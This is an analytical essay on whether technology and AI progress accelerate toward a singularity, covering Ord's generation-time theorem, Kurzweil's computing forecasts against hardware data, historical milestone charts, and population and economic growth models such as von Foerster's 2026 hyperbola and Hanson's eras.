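In an earlier model, *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, Ray Solomonoff (1985) asked what would happen once there were as many artificial researchers as human computer scientists. He estimated that computing costs were halving every four years. He reasoned that with twice as many researchers, the next halving would take two years.

In Ord's simpler version, AI systems do all the research needed to keep computers improving. Each doubling of computer speed also doubles the speed of the researchers, so the next doubling takes half as long. If the first takes 2 years, the second takes 1 year, the third half a year, and so on. The whole infinite series takes 4 years.

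Solomonoff's own version has two equations. The research community grows at a rate equal to spending multiplied by computing power per dollar, and computing power per dollar grows at a percentage rate proportional to the size of the community. Together, they make the community's growth depend on the square of its size, so the model has a singularity at any positive level of spending. If annual spending is enough to buy a tenth of the human community's capacity at the starting price, the modeled community becomes infinite after about 11 years. With a tenth of that spending, it takes about 21 years.

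The simple version assumes that every doubling needs the same amount of research. If each needs 1.5 times as much as the last, the doublings take 2 years, 1.5 years, 1.125 years and so on, for a total of 8 years. If each needs twice as much, every doubling takes 2 years and there is no singularity. Ord points out that sustaining Moore's law has required more and more labour and capital.

### Ord's theorem on generation time

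All the models so far treat feedback as continuous, as if each improvement instantly helped with the next. Real feedback comes in rounds, and Ord calls the length of a round the generation time. His example is a microphone too near a loudspeaker. If they are 30 metres apart, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to cross the gap, so the volume rises in steps a tenth of a second long. An AI system that helps to build its successor may take months to complete a round.

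Whether growth reaches infinity in finite time can depend on whether it is continuous or happens in steps. If A starts at 1 and grows continuously at the rate dA/dt = A², it reaches infinity at t = 1. If each round instead takes one unit of time and adds A² at the end, A is only 2 at t = 1, and the next rounds bring it to 6, 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million. This growth is double exponential, but A is still finite after any number of rounds.

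Ord proves that a process made up of rounds has a singularity if and only if it meets two conditions:

- The generation times shrink so quickly that infinitely many rounds fit into a finite time. He names this the Zeno condition, after the philosopher of the paradoxes about infinitely divided motion.
- A rises above every finite level as the rounds go on.

A singularity requires both that the times of the rounds have a finite sum and that the additions to A do not. Easily meeting one condition doesn't make up for failing the other. If the nth round takes 1/n of a year and multiplies A by 2^A, A grows enormously in each round, but the times add up to 1 + ½ + ⅓ + …, which is infinite, so there is no singularity. If the nth round instead takes 1/n^1.01 of a year and adds only 1/n to A, the times have a finite sum and the additions do not, so A becomes infinite on a definite date.

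Any fixed minimum generation time rules out a singularity. If no generation can take less than a week, at most about 520 fit into ten years. Each adds a finite amount, so the total after ten years is finite, whatever the formula for the gains. A shrinking doubling time doesn't guarantee a singularity, because larger gains per generation can shorten it indefinitely while generations stay the same length.

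Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, reach a similar result with a model in which better AI systems speed up research only after a fixed deployment delay. Any delay, however short, removes the singularity and leaves roughly double exponential growth. The proof assumes that all feedback through better AI researchers is delayed, so it doesn't cover a system with a second, instant feedback channel.

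Ord thinks there is very likely a minimum generation time, though this is an engineering question that the theorem can't settle. Some loops can already take only seconds, such as an AI system rewriting the software that surrounds it. But such loops change only a small part of what makes the system capable, and he expects their gains to run out unless slower parts of the process, such as training a new model or designing new chip-making machines, also improve. He thinks growth could plausibly speed up as generation times fell, settle into a much faster exponential once they stopped falling, and finally level off as an S-curve.

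### How early an observer could detect acceleration

Li and colleagues also ask when an observer could know that the process was accelerating. In their basic model, without the delay, improvements arrive at random. Each multiplies capability by some factor, and higher capability shortens the average wait for the next. Randomness does not change whether a singularity occurs, but it replaces the single date with a spread of possible dates.

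In an illustrative case with r = 1.39 and a starting pace of about one doubling every 4.5 months, the smooth equation reaches infinity after 16.65 months. If progress comes in improvements of 1% each, the date falls between 15.5 and 17.9 months in nine runs out of ten. If each improvement doubles capability, that range widens to between 9.7 and 31.9 months. Waiting does little to make the date more predictable, because the uncertainty stays equally large in proportion to the time remaining, even for an observer who knows every parameter.

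The detection test favours the observer, who sees every improvement as it arrives, knows the starting rate, and knows exactly how much faster each improvement would make the next one if progress is accelerating. After a preset number of improvements, the observer decides between steady exponential growth and acceleration, with at most a 5% chance of error either way.

| Gain from each improvement | Improvements needed | Average months until the decision | Average months left before the singularity |
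|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 130 | 6.6 | 10.1 |
| 10% | 30 | 11.4 | 5.6 |
| 100% | 9 | 17.3 | 1.7 |
| 900% | 5 | 24.9 | 0.3 |

Acceleration is easier to detect early when it comes from many small improvements than from a few large ones, which give almost no warning. If each improvement speeds up the next by an eighth as much, the test needs only about four times as many improvements to detect the acceleration. The speed-ups accumulate, so later gaps between improvements differ more from a steady pace and provide more evidence.

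Li and colleagues stress that the months are not forecasts. Real observers see published papers and new models, and they don't know the starting rate. A positive result also wouldn't show that a singularity was coming, because the test's alternative is steady exponential growth, and a double exponential accelerates too. In Ord's example, some measure of AI grows by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. If that pattern continued, the measure would follow e^(0.05t²), which has the same shape as the formula Kurzweil printed for his own model and has no singularity. Whether a process reaches infinity depends on its behaviour at every level up to infinity, so measurements over a limited range can't settle the question without a strong assumption about the rest of the curve.

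### What a singularity in a model means

Solomonoff did not expect infinite computing power. He wrote that such infinities in science usually mean that the equations stop being valid as the date approaches. He expected growth by a factor of at least 100 over the eleven years, which he thought shocking enough. He was least confident in the assumption that computing would keep getting exponentially cheaper. Each past drop in cost had depended on radically new technologies, and he could offer only faith, based on past performance, that more would be discovered.

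CITP's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, a post by the computer scientist Ed Felten, therefore argues against a claim that hardly anyone makes. Felten knows of no theoretical reason to expect machine intelligence to improve at a literally infinite rate, and he rightly adds that growth can be faster than exponential without a singularity. But a model that fails near its singularity can still correctly predict an enormous rise before that point.

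Nagy and colleagues read the date when a growth curve reaches infinity as a sign that the trend can't last and that the process must start following different rules before then. The change can just as well be a slowdown. In 1960, three researchers fitted a hyperbola to world population that reaches infinity on 13 November 2026, but falling birth rates broke the trend decades before that date. The date in such a model is best understood as the latest the old pattern could end, and it doesn't indicate what will replace that pattern.

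A quantity can become infinite without anything dramatic happening. Ord gives the example of the average time a system works before it makes a mistake. If the system becomes perfectly reliable at a fixed set of tasks, this time is infinite, but its success rate has only risen to 100%. He thinks the same applies to a popular measure of AI progress from the research organisation METR, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a system can complete with a 50% success rate. An infinite value would mean perfect performance on the kinds of task in the test, but the system could still be poor at learning on the job or at anything else the test leaves out.

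Change can be fast even without a singularity. If capability doubled in every round and each round took at least a week, there would be no singularity, but capability could still grow by a factor of about 4.5 quadrillion in a year. In Ord's own, much milder example, AI makes research ten times faster and the shape of the curve stays the same, so every year brings a decade of progress at the old pace.

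## What the history of technology shows

Kurzweil's 2001 formula forecast how much computing power a given sum would buy in particular years. Many of those years have passed, so the forecasts can be compared with what that money actually bought. The wider claim that technology of every kind accelerates depends on evidence from other fields and on lists of milestones that go back billions of years.

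### What a thousand dollars buys

The formula gives about 1.1 × 10¹⁷ calculations per second per $1,000 for 2026. Kurzweil also expected $1,000 to buy the capacity of one human brain around 2023. He estimated that capacity at 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second, assuming 100 billion neurons, 1,000 connections per neuron, and 200 calculations per second per connection.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, estimates that the average dollar spent on AI chips at the end of 2025 bought 1.4 × 10¹² bit-operations per second. This unit is a chip's operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works with, which allows comparison between chips of different precision. At 16 bits, $1,000 therefore bought about 8.8 × 10¹³ operations per second, and at 8 bits twice as many.

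Kurzweil's figures after 2000 assume at least a hundredfold saving from neural-network calculations. AI chips are built for neural networks and get much of their speed from simple, low-precision arithmetic, so their performance already reflects at least part of this saving. The last row of the table still includes the full factor of 100 for them.

| How the operations are counted | Per second per $1,000, end of 2025 | Formula's 2026 figure is higher by | Year the formula reached this level | Cost of one brain's capacity |
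|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 8.8 × 10¹³ | 1,300 times | 2016 | $229,000 |
| 8-bit | 1.8 × 10¹⁴ | 630 times | 2017 | $114,000 |
| 16-bit, times 100 | 8.8 × 10¹⁵ | 13 times | 2022 | $2,300 |

So computing is between three and ten years behind the formula, and probably nearer ten. Inflation accounts for a little of this. Kurzweil's $1,000 was worth nearly twice as much as $1,000 in 2025, so correcting for inflation would roughly halve each gap. Other details make the hardware look better. Epoch AI uses each chip's peak speed and the price of the chip or card alone, while Kurzweil charted whole computers. Our World in Data's similar series, *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025), also leaves out the cost of electricity and cooling. According to its notes, better software often brings large speed-ups that no hardware series records.

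The forecast for 2023 was wrong by every measure in the table. Early that year, a brain's worth of 16-bit operations cost about $570,000, or $5,700 with the extra factor of 100. At the current rate of improvement, the price would fall to $1,000 around 2039 without the factor and around the end of 2027 with it.

The gap is also widening. Epoch AI finds that performance per dollar grew by about 49% a year from 2023 to 2025, doubling every 1.7 years (plausible range 1.4 to 2.3). Under Kurzweil's formula, it should by now double every 0.9 years. Three years is a short period, and growth was nearly flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled performance per dollar each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. But a longer comparison gives the same pace. Nvidia's GB300, on sale in 2025, is about 37 times as cost-effective as its P100 of 2016, while the formula gives a nearly 800-fold increase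 over those nine years.

Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, account for new types of chip and cloud computing, and find that the cost of computation has kept falling rapidly. The decline did not slow until the mid-2010s. These findings support Premise 2 fairly well, since specialised AI chips kept growth in computing going after the date when Kurzweil expected Moore's law to end. However, those chips are made of silicon, not the carbon nanotubes he favoured.

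### The longer record of computing

Kurzweil's evidence that growth itself speeds up came from 49 machines. Nordhaus (2007), in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, collected prices and performance for 253 devices. His unit of computing power is the speed of a person with pencil and paper who adds two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiplies them in 80. By 2006, the cost of a unit of computing power had fallen by a factor of about seven trillion compared with hand calculation.

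The fall was far from smooth. The table compares Nordhaus's estimates with the doubling times in Kurzweil's formula.

| Period | Years for cost to halve (Nordhaus) | Doubling time in mid-period (Kurzweil's formula) |
|---|---|---|
| 1945–55 | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| 1955–65 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| 1965–75 | 1.9 | 1.7 |
| 1975–85 | 3.2 | 1.5 |
| 1985–95 | 0.9 | 1.4 |
| 1995–2006 | 1.1 | 1.2 |

Nordhaus finds that computing productivity grew around 3% a year before the 1940s, probably close to the rate for the economy as a whole. The trend then broke, most likely in 1944. Kurzweil's doubling every three years between 1910 and 1950 is an average across that break, which makes a sudden change look gradual. Progress was clearly faster after 1980 than between 1945 and 1980, so it did accelerate, but in two jumps with a slowdown between them. Nordhaus could not explain the slowdown.

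His dates for each type of machine support one part of premise 2. In his data, vacuum-tube computers run from 1942 to 1961, transistor machines from 1956 to 1979, and microprocessors from 1971. Each new type was in use before the previous one disappeared, as Kurzweil says it should be. However, the slowest decade of growth after the war came during the move from transistor machines to microprocessors, so a new paradigm can arrive in time and still take years to restore the old rate.

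Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011) give Kurzweil better support in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*. They kept only the record-setting machines in their six data series, five of which reach back into the nineteenth century. A plain exponential fitted none of the six, because doubling times had shrunk. The reason they shrank is unclear from the tests, since a hyperbola, a double exponential and two exponentials joined at a break all fitted about equally well. The joined exponentials scored best in five of the six series, but Nagy and colleagues don't treat the breaks as real revolutions, and they warn that anyone free to choose the segments can tell almost any story.

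The case for acceleration depends partly on when the data end. *What Next?*, a 1999 paper on goals for computing research, also noted that a century of progress seemed to be accelerating. Like Kurzweil's essay, it appeared near the end of the fastest twenty years in Nordhaus's series. Any curve fitted then with steadily shrinking doubling times would put today's doubling time below about a year, but the measured figure is 1.7 years. Nagy and colleagues mention that the cost of a chip factory, estimated to be doubling every three years, could slow progress.

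### Genomes, aircraft and other technologies

One of Kurzweil's favourite examples outside computing was the Human Genome Project. Critics had said it would take thousands of years at the speed of the first machines, but it finished slightly ahead of its fifteen-year schedule. The US National Human Genome Research Institute put the cost of sequencing one genome at about $95 million in 2001, $7 million in late 2007, $8,000 in late 2011, $1,200 in 2015 and $500 in 2022. The cost therefore halved about every 19 months until late 2007, then, with new sequencing methods, every five months until late 2011, every 18 months until 2015, and only about every five years after that.

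In genome sequencing, a new paradigm replaced an old one and brought a huge gain, as premise 2 predicts. But progress then slowed and has not yet returned to its earlier pace. Someone extrapolating the cost curve in 2011 would have expected a genome to cost less than a cent by 2022.

Aircraft are a harder case for the law. The Technium's *Was Moore's Law Inevitable?* recounts that the US Air Force was among the first organisations to plot technological trends systematically. It did so in the early 1950s because a new type of plane took decades to design, approve and deliver. The Wright brothers flew at an airspeed of about 48 km/h in 1903, and the X-15 rocket plane reached 7,274 km/h in 1967. Top speed therefore doubled about every nine years, through propellers, jets and rockets. At that pace the record would now be around 750,000 km/h, but no piloted aeroplane has beaten the X-15, and passengers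 have flown more slowly since Concorde retired in 2003.

Craft faster than the X-15 were possible, since astronauts had already travelled at several times its speed. But there was too little demand for them, because heat, fuel and noise made extra speed more expensive than it was worth to airlines and air forces. Kurzweil's account of how one technology replaces another depends on buyers always wanting more of the same quantity. Buyers of computing have wanted more for a century, but engineers can't guarantee that they always will.

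Kurzweil could reply that his 2024 version of the law covers information technologies, not aircraft. *The Second Machine Age* makes a similar distinction, arguing that batteries had not improved exponentially because they are chemical devices. MIRI's *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology* quotes the book but agrees that exponential trends are surprisingly common. The narrower law is easier to defend but explains less, since factories, power stations and medical trials do not become information technologies just because computers help run them.

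Studies across many fields support steady exponential improvement more than a rising rate of improvement. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2020) reviews work going back to 1965 and concludes that each technology tends to improve by a constant percentage a year over the long run. Short stretches can look like S-curves, but they do not level off for long. This contradicts critics who expect every trend to flatten soon, but it also does not support Kurzweil's second feedback, which should make the percentage itself rise. *Discovering a Regularity* (2019) claims that a single law fits 800 years of small arms, but it compares several candidate models and keeps the one that fits best, which makes a neat result more likely.

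### Milestones from the origin of life to the present

Kurzweil's broadest evidence is a chart in *The Singularity Is Near* that plots lists of major events in the history of life and technology. The horizontal axis shows how long ago each event happened, and the vertical axis shows how much time passed before the next one. Both axes are logarithmic, so each step is a factor of ten. The points lie close to a straight line, with gaps of billions of years at one end and a few years at the other.

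Much of this line results from how the chart is built. The next event on a list can't come later than the present, so a gap can never be longer than the time since the event that opened it. If one event happened t years ago and the next happened t/r years ago, the gap between them is t × (1 − 1/r). That is half of t when r is 2 and nine-tenths of t when r is 10. On a chart that covers ten orders of magnitude, the difference is hardly visible. Any list whose entries thin out in rough proportion to their age will therefore produce a line with a slope of about 1.

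*The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity* (Modis, 2026) lists 14 milestones that show the effect, from the domestication of fire to AI, which Modis dates to 2023. Here are seven of them, with ages counted back from that year.

| Milestone | Years ago | Years to the next milestone | Gap as a share of age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domestication of fire | 700,000 | 400,000 | 57% |
| Earliest rock art | 40,000 | 30,000 | 75% |
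| Wheel and writing | 5,473 | 2,914 | 53% |
| Zero and decimals | 1,438 | 928 | 65% |
| Industrial revolution | 223 | 103 | 46% |
| Modern physics, electricity, cars | 120 | 46 | 38% |
| Nuclear energy, DNA, transistor | 74 | 46 | 62% |

The ages differ by a factor of nearly ten thousand, while the share stays between 38% and 75%. If the list stops at the Renaissance, which Modis dates to 1513, and ages are counted back from then, the shares similarly run from 48% to 76%, apart from the final gap, which must be 100%. A scholar in 1513 with this list could have drawn the same line and concluded that history was about to reach its climax.

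The choice of milestones is also a problem. Modis puts electricity, the telephone, radio, the car and the aeroplane into one milestone, and nuclear energy, DNA and the transistor into another. Listing them separately would make the gaps in the twentieth century much shorter. Modis tried to reduce subjectivity by drawing on Nobel laureates and other reputable sources, but nearly all of them are modern, so their agreement can't remove a shared bias towards recent events. A better test would use lists compiled in earlier centuries.

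These objections limit the precision of Kurzweil's chart, but they don't make the acceleration an illusion. Evenly spaced events would form a flat line on the chart, and nobody could list as many inventions per century for the Stone Age as for the twentieth century. But the chart can't give a reliable rate of acceleration or show that the gaps between events shrink to zero in our own time.

The same caution applies to a later fit by Andrey Korotayev. In *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, he re-analysed the series that Kurzweil had taken from Modis and found an almost perfect hyperbola, with major events arriving at a rate of about 2/(2029 − t) per year, where t is the calendar year. He found nearly the same curve, with a date of 2027, in a list compiled independently by the Russian physicist Alexander Panov. Under the first equation, each gap between events lasts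 about half the time left before 2029. That is close to the pattern in the table above, so a list of events with roughly proportional spacing will fit the equation well whatever caused the spacing. Korotayev thinks the date more likely marks the point where global change starts to slow down, and he expects no enormous acceleration at the end of the curve.

### How Modis gets an S-curve

Modis reached that conclusion earlier, with a different argument. He assumes that a milestone's importance is the complexity it adds multiplied by the time until the next milestone. If all milestones are equally important, the complexity each one adds is inversely proportional to that time. In his units, fire adds 1/400,000 and the Internet, which he dates to 1995, adds 1/28.

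Modis then numbers the milestones and fits a bell-shaped curve to the jumps in complexity. Total complexity therefore follows an S-curve, which is steepest where the bell peaks. In the 2026 paper, the peak is at milestone 13.7, between the Internet and AI. The curve gives a jump of 0.037 for AI. The reciprocal of the jump is the number of years until the next milestone, in this case 27, which puts that milestone around 2050. Modis expects it to be a cluster of advances in bioengineering, neuroscience, nanotechnology and quantum computing. By the same arithmetic, the two gaps after that would be about 35 and 57 years.

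The data contain no decline. The jump for the Internet is the largest of the thirteen, and the peak of the bell curve comes from the shape Modis chose to fit. *Potential Nested Accelerating Returns Logistic Growth in Big History* points out that the same figures can be read as the first half of an S-curve or as a run-up to a singularity. The case for a slowdown depends on the last few gaps, which are 103, 46, 46 and 28 years. If the AI milestone were the 2012 breakthrough in image recognition instead of the one dated 2023, the last gap would be 17 years and most of the apparent levelling-off would disappear. Modis reports a very close fit (R² = 0.98), but the earliest jumps are so small that the last four or five points almost entirely determine that number.

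The forecasts have also changed. Modis (2002), in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, used thirteen lists that began with the big bang and concluded that complexity had already reached its maximum rate of growth. Singularity Weblog's *Ultimate Constraint and the Probability of Singularity* reports that he dated that maximum to about 1990. Twenty years after the first paper, Modis's update to *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* noted that an exponential trend would have produced new milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, and that none had appeared. His S-curve put the next one around 2033. Modis (2025), in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, counted AI as a milestone about as important as the Internet. The new list covers only human history, so the two series aren't strictly comparable, but the AI milestone's date of 2023 is closer to the last exponential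 date, 2018, than to the S-curve's 2033.

Modis's point about missing milestones still counts against Kurzweil. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012), he calculated that the exponential pattern required more milestones in 2025 alone than in the whole twentieth century. Nobody has proposed such a list for 2025. Some important events are recognised only decades later, but hardly enough to outnumber a century of milestones such as electricity, flight, antibiotics and the computer.

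In the 2012 paper, Modis also answers Kurzweil's claim that a series of S-curves can continue indefinitely. He argues that the small curves fit inside a larger S-curve, which levels off as well. He cites the discovery of the stable chemical elements, which came in four waves over three centuries, and the building of Italy's railways, which came in three waves. In his model, the small curves last longest in the middle of the large one and get shorter towards its end. Rapid turnover of products, which Kurzweil would take as a sign of acceleration, can therefore be a sign that the larger curve is levelling off.

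Elements and railway routes are obviously finite, but it isn't clear that ways of computing are. Modis addresses this with a general rule that a process can't seriously affect society until it has reached about a tenth of its final size, so one that already does can't grow much more than tenfold. Computing breaks this rule, because computers guided astronauts to the Moon in 1969, and in Nordhaus's data the typical machine of 2000–2006 was about 11,000 times as powerful as that of the 1970s.

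Early data seldom show where an S-curve will level off. In 2012 Modis expected the number of transistors on a microprocessor to grow less than eightfold before levelling off in the late 2020s, which implies a ceiling of about 25 billion. Nvidia's 2022 H100 chip has 80 billion, although it is bigger and more specialised than the Intel processors he tracked. The problem is even clearer with world population. Modis fits one S-curve to data since 1900 that levels off at around ten billion people, and another to data since the time of Christ that levels off at 1.75 trillion.

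Christopher Magee and Tessaleno Devezas studied profound social changes over shorter periods and, according to Modis, also expected complexity to decline at some point. Their agreement is weak support for any particular date, because almost everyone in the dispute, including Kurzweil, accepts that growth must end eventually.

### How Kurzweil's forecasts turned out

Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) described the world of 2009 in detail. In a 2010 essay, *How My Predictions Are Faring*, he divided this description into 147 predictions and graded them himself. He judged 115 entirely correct, 12 essentially correct, 17 partly correct and 3 wrong. He counted the first two groups as successes, for a success rate of 86%.

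Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, wanted a judgement from people who had not made the predictions. He split the same chapter into 172 statements and recruited nine volunteers through the discussion site LessWrong. They rated statements on a five-point scale from true to false, with an average of about three ratings per statement. In the results he published in 2013, about 42% of the ratings were "true" or "weakly true", about 43% were "false" or "weakly false", and the rest were undecided.

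The two scores differ partly because the statements are loosely worded. Many describe a technology as common or typical, and a generous judge can count them as true if the technology merely exists. Others are harder to interpret generously. Kurzweil predicted in the book that people would create most text in 2009 by speaking to their computers, and they plainly didn't. The volunteers were self-selected and few, but they had less at stake than Kurzweil, so their figure deserves more weight. Armstrong thought their figure was a good result for specific forecasts made ten years ahead.

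Kurzweil's forecasts for 2019 did much worse. Armstrong repeated the exercise in 2020, asking 34 volunteers to rate 105 statements and ignore the effects of the pandemic. More than half of the ratings were "false", the lowest on the scale. If technology followed smooth curves, accuracy should fall less than this over a longer horizon, because short-term noise would average out.

The method works best for forecasting hardware. In the 2001 essay, Kurzweil estimated that one brain performs 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second, and he expected supercomputers to reach that speed by 2010 and personal computers by around 2020. Two American supercomputers, Sequoia and Titan, passed it at peak in 2012, only two years late. The second forecast failed because prices fell too slowly for a $1,000 computer to reach that speed, whereas governments could pay for bigger supercomputers.

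### Do forecasters pick dates within their own lifetimes?

Some critics suspect that forecasters' predicted dates reflect their hope of living to benefit from the technology. In 1993 Pattie Maes, a computer scientist at MIT, listed colleagues who had publicly predicted that people would copy their minds into computers, and compared their predicted dates with the years in which they would turn seventy. According to her colleague Rodney Brooks, the two matched for every person on the list. The writer Kevin Kelly later proposed the Maes–Garreau law, named after Maes and the journalist Joel Garreau. It holds that most favourable predictions about future technology fall just before the latest date at which the forecaster could still be alive to benefit.

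The original evidence for the Maes-Garreau law was an anecdote about a few people in one place. Armstrong and Kaj Sotala tested the law more widely in *How We're Predicting AI — or Failing to* (2012). They collected 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which gave a usable date for human-level AI, and compared those dates with each forecaster's life expectancy. If the law held, the dates should have clustered near the end of the forecasters' lives. Instead, they were spread widely, many well before that point and many well after. Armstrong and Sotala didn't test predictions about uploading, which forecasters have a more personal reason to hope for, so Maes could still be right about her colleagues.

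Armstrong and Sotala found that forecasters of every period tended to put human-level AI 15 to 25 years ahead, and that experts' dates looked much like those of amateurs and of people whose predictions had already failed. Kurzweil fits this pattern less well than most. In 2005 his date for human-level AI was 2029, 24 years ahead, but he has not moved it since, and it is now three years away.

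## What economic and population history shows

Individual technologies have mostly improved at a fairly steady percentage a year. Overall progress could still have accelerated, because a larger population can work on more technologies at once. World population and world output are the two series long enough to test this. Both grew faster and faster over thousands of years, with long interruptions, and both stopped accelerating in the second half of the twentieth century. Researchers disagree about what drove the acceleration and whether it could start again.

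### The hyperbola that ended in 2026

In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, of the University of Illinois, published a paper in *Science* called *Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026*. They argued, as IBTimes UK recounted in *Another Doomsday?* (2026), that people communicate and cooperate, and so might escape the limits on other species. Crowding slows the growth of most animal populations. For people, the three researchers let the growth rate rise with the size of the population. They fitted the resulting curve to 24 estimates covering about 2,000 years and obtained

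N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99,

where N is world population and t is the year. The .87 stands for 13 November, with a margin of error of about five and a half years either way.

The table compares the formula's value at the start of each year with the actual population. The actual figures up to 1990 come from the economist Michael Kremer's *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), and the last figure comes from the United Nations' *WPP2024 Key Messages* (2024).

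| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1970 | 3.3 | 3.7 |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.5 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2024 | 63 | 8.2 |

For three decades the population was larger than the formula predicted. In 1987 Stuart Umpleby, of George Washington University, published a note called *World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule*. The population fell below the prediction around 1993, and about 8.3 billion people were alive when the predicted date arrived.

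The growth rate had started to fall much earlier. The curve implied that it would rise from 1.5% a year in 1960 to 2.1% in 1980 and 2.7% in 1990. In Kremer's data it peaked at 2.0% in the 1960s and was down to 1.8% by the 1980s. Very fast growth in the 1950s and 1960s had put the population above the curve, so the slowdown took another twenty years to show in the total population.

World population growth has slowed because women are having fewer children. They had about four each in the mid-1970s and have about 2.2 today, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Weltbevölkerungstag*. The United Nations expects the population to peak at around 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s.

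The 1960 model predicted an infinite population in 2026, which exponential growth cannot produce. Some coverage of the anniversary, such as UA.News' *Von Foerster's 2026 humanity collapse prediction did not come true* (2026), nevertheless describes the model as exponential. Steady growth of 2% a year from 1960 would have led to about 11 billion people in 2026, which is too high but much closer to the actual population.

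### More people, more ideas, more people

Von Foerster and his colleagues, who were engineers, gave no economic model for their curve, but Kremer supplied one. An invention costs the same to make however many people use it. If each person has the same chance of inventing something, a population twice as large produces inventions twice as fast, and everybody can use all of them. For most of history, better technology then supported a larger population but left each person about as poor as before.

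The hyperbola follows in three steps. Let p be population, A the level of technology and g the inventiveness of each person.

1. Output on a fixed amount of land is A·p^α, with α below 1 because each extra worker adds less than the last. Births and deaths keep output per person, A·p^(α−1), at subsistence. In percentage terms, p therefore grows 1/(1 − α) times as fast as A.
2. The percentage growth rate of A is g·p.
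3. The percentage growth rate of p is therefore g·p/(1 − α), so dp/dt = [g/(1 − α)]·p².

The square makes the growth hyperbolic, with infinity at a finite date.

Kremer tested the third step on 37 periods since one million BC. Each additional billion people was associated with a growth rate about 0.52 percentage points higher, and population alone accounted for 92% of the variation in growth rates. If population had kept to that relationship from its 1990 level, it would have become infinite in about 36 years, again in 2026. But the 0.52 estimate is sensitive to the choice of dates. It rose to 1.11 points when Kremer used only evenly spaced dates, which left him eleven periods.

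His second test compared societies that had no contact with one another before European voyages, such as those of Eurasia, the Americas and Australia. The larger regions had started with more people and made faster technological progress. The mechanism predicts this, but there are only a handful of cases, and a larger region also has more plants and animals to domesticate.

The simple model assumes that population adjusts at once to better technology, and it can't explain the recent slowdown in population growth. Kremer therefore dropped that assumption in a fuller version. Because population can grow only so fast, income per person starts to rise once technology improves faster than that. Above some level of income, people have fewer children, so the acceleration eventually causes the slowdown. This explanation fits the timing of the fall in births, although Kremer already knew about the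 fall when he built it into the model.

The same theory implies slow growth in the coming century. Kremer considered a version, proposed by Charles Jones, in which ideas get harder to find as technology advances. In this version, technology's growth rate is proportional to the population's, and twice as high with the numbers Kremer chose to match history. If population stops growing in the 2080s, technological progress should eventually fade too. A rising share of people in research can delay this, but not indefinitely, because the share can't exceed 100%.

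Sandberg reports a more hopeful reply from the systems theorist Francis Heylighen. Parents now have fewer children and invest more in each, so a better-educated population could keep technology advancing as population growth levels off. But this would restore hyperbolic growth only if output were accelerating, which it isn't.

### Hanson's eras

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000), the economist Robin Hanson modeled the history of world output as a series of eras, each with steady exponential growth. He used 54 estimates going back to two million BC. His preferred model has three eras, each growing more than a hundred times as fast as the one before.

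| Era | Doubling time | When it became dominant |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | about 2 million BC |
| Farming | 909 years | about 4900 BC |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 |

When Hanson wrote, world output was doubling about every 15 years, which was slower than the industrial growth rate in his model. He attributed the gap to a long, gradual transition in which the farming era's slow growth still held back the total. His model missed the data by 1.7% on average, compared with 10% for the best-fitting hyperbola, which reached infinity in 2004. His model fits better partly because it has eight adjustable parameters, while a hyperbola has two or three.

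Hanson bases his forecast for the next era on the ratios between the doubling times of past eras. The doubling time fell by a factor of about 246 from hunting to farming and 144 from farming to industry. He added a third ratio, about 152, by comparing hunting with the growth of animal brains over the previous 550 million years. If the next era speeds up by one of these factors, the doubling time will fall from 6.3 years to 1.3, 2.3 or 2.2 weeks, respectively. An economy that doubles every two weeks grows 67 million-fold in a year. The industrial era has already produced as many doublings as hunting or farming did, so by this reasoning the next era could begin at any time this century.

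The agreement between the three answers is less impressive than it seems. Hanson also fitted a plain sum of four exponentials, which missed the data by 1.8%. That model gives doubling times for the next era from about two and a half weeks to four years, and start dates from 1963 to 2162. Most of the forecast therefore depends on a difference of a tenth of a percentage point in how closely the models fit the data.

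Growth since 2000 also counts against the preferred model. Under its definition of dominance, the old and new eras should have contributed equally to growth in 2020, which would put growth at about 5.5% a year. *Hyperbolic growth*, an essay based on the economic historian Brad DeLong's estimates, reports that the doubling of world output that ended in 1975 took 15 years. The next took 20 years, and the one after that more than 20, which means growth below 3.5% a year. A series of eras with steady growth rates may still describe history better than one smooth curve, but there is no sign yet of an industrial era with a doubling time of 6.3 years.

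### Roodman's random curve and Garfinkel's objection

In 2020, the economist David Roodman returned to the single accelerating curve but added chance. In Coefficient Giving's *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, the growth rate of world output depends on its level, and random shocks push output up or down. The shocks have lasting effects because a setback also reduces later growth. The same process could therefore produce very different histories, and the model gives a range of possible futures. When Roodman fitted it to output since 10,000 BC, the median date at which output became infinite was 2047.

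Roodman took the result as a sign that the world economy is less stable over the long run than a century of steady growth suggests, not as a forecast of infinite output. He argued that earlier slowdowns each ended in a burst of innovation, such as the European Enlightenment, and thought it impossible to be sure whether the recent one would. But *Historical economic growth trends*, by AI Impacts, finds that growth over the last half-century lagged very far behind the long-term trend.

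Ben Garfinkel, then a researcher at Oxford, objected in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) that the early data are too poor to choose between these models. Growth was faster after the Industrial Revolution than before it. But distinguishing a smooth acceleration from a single jump requires knowing whether growth was already speeding up during the farming era, and the figures for that period are mostly guesswork.

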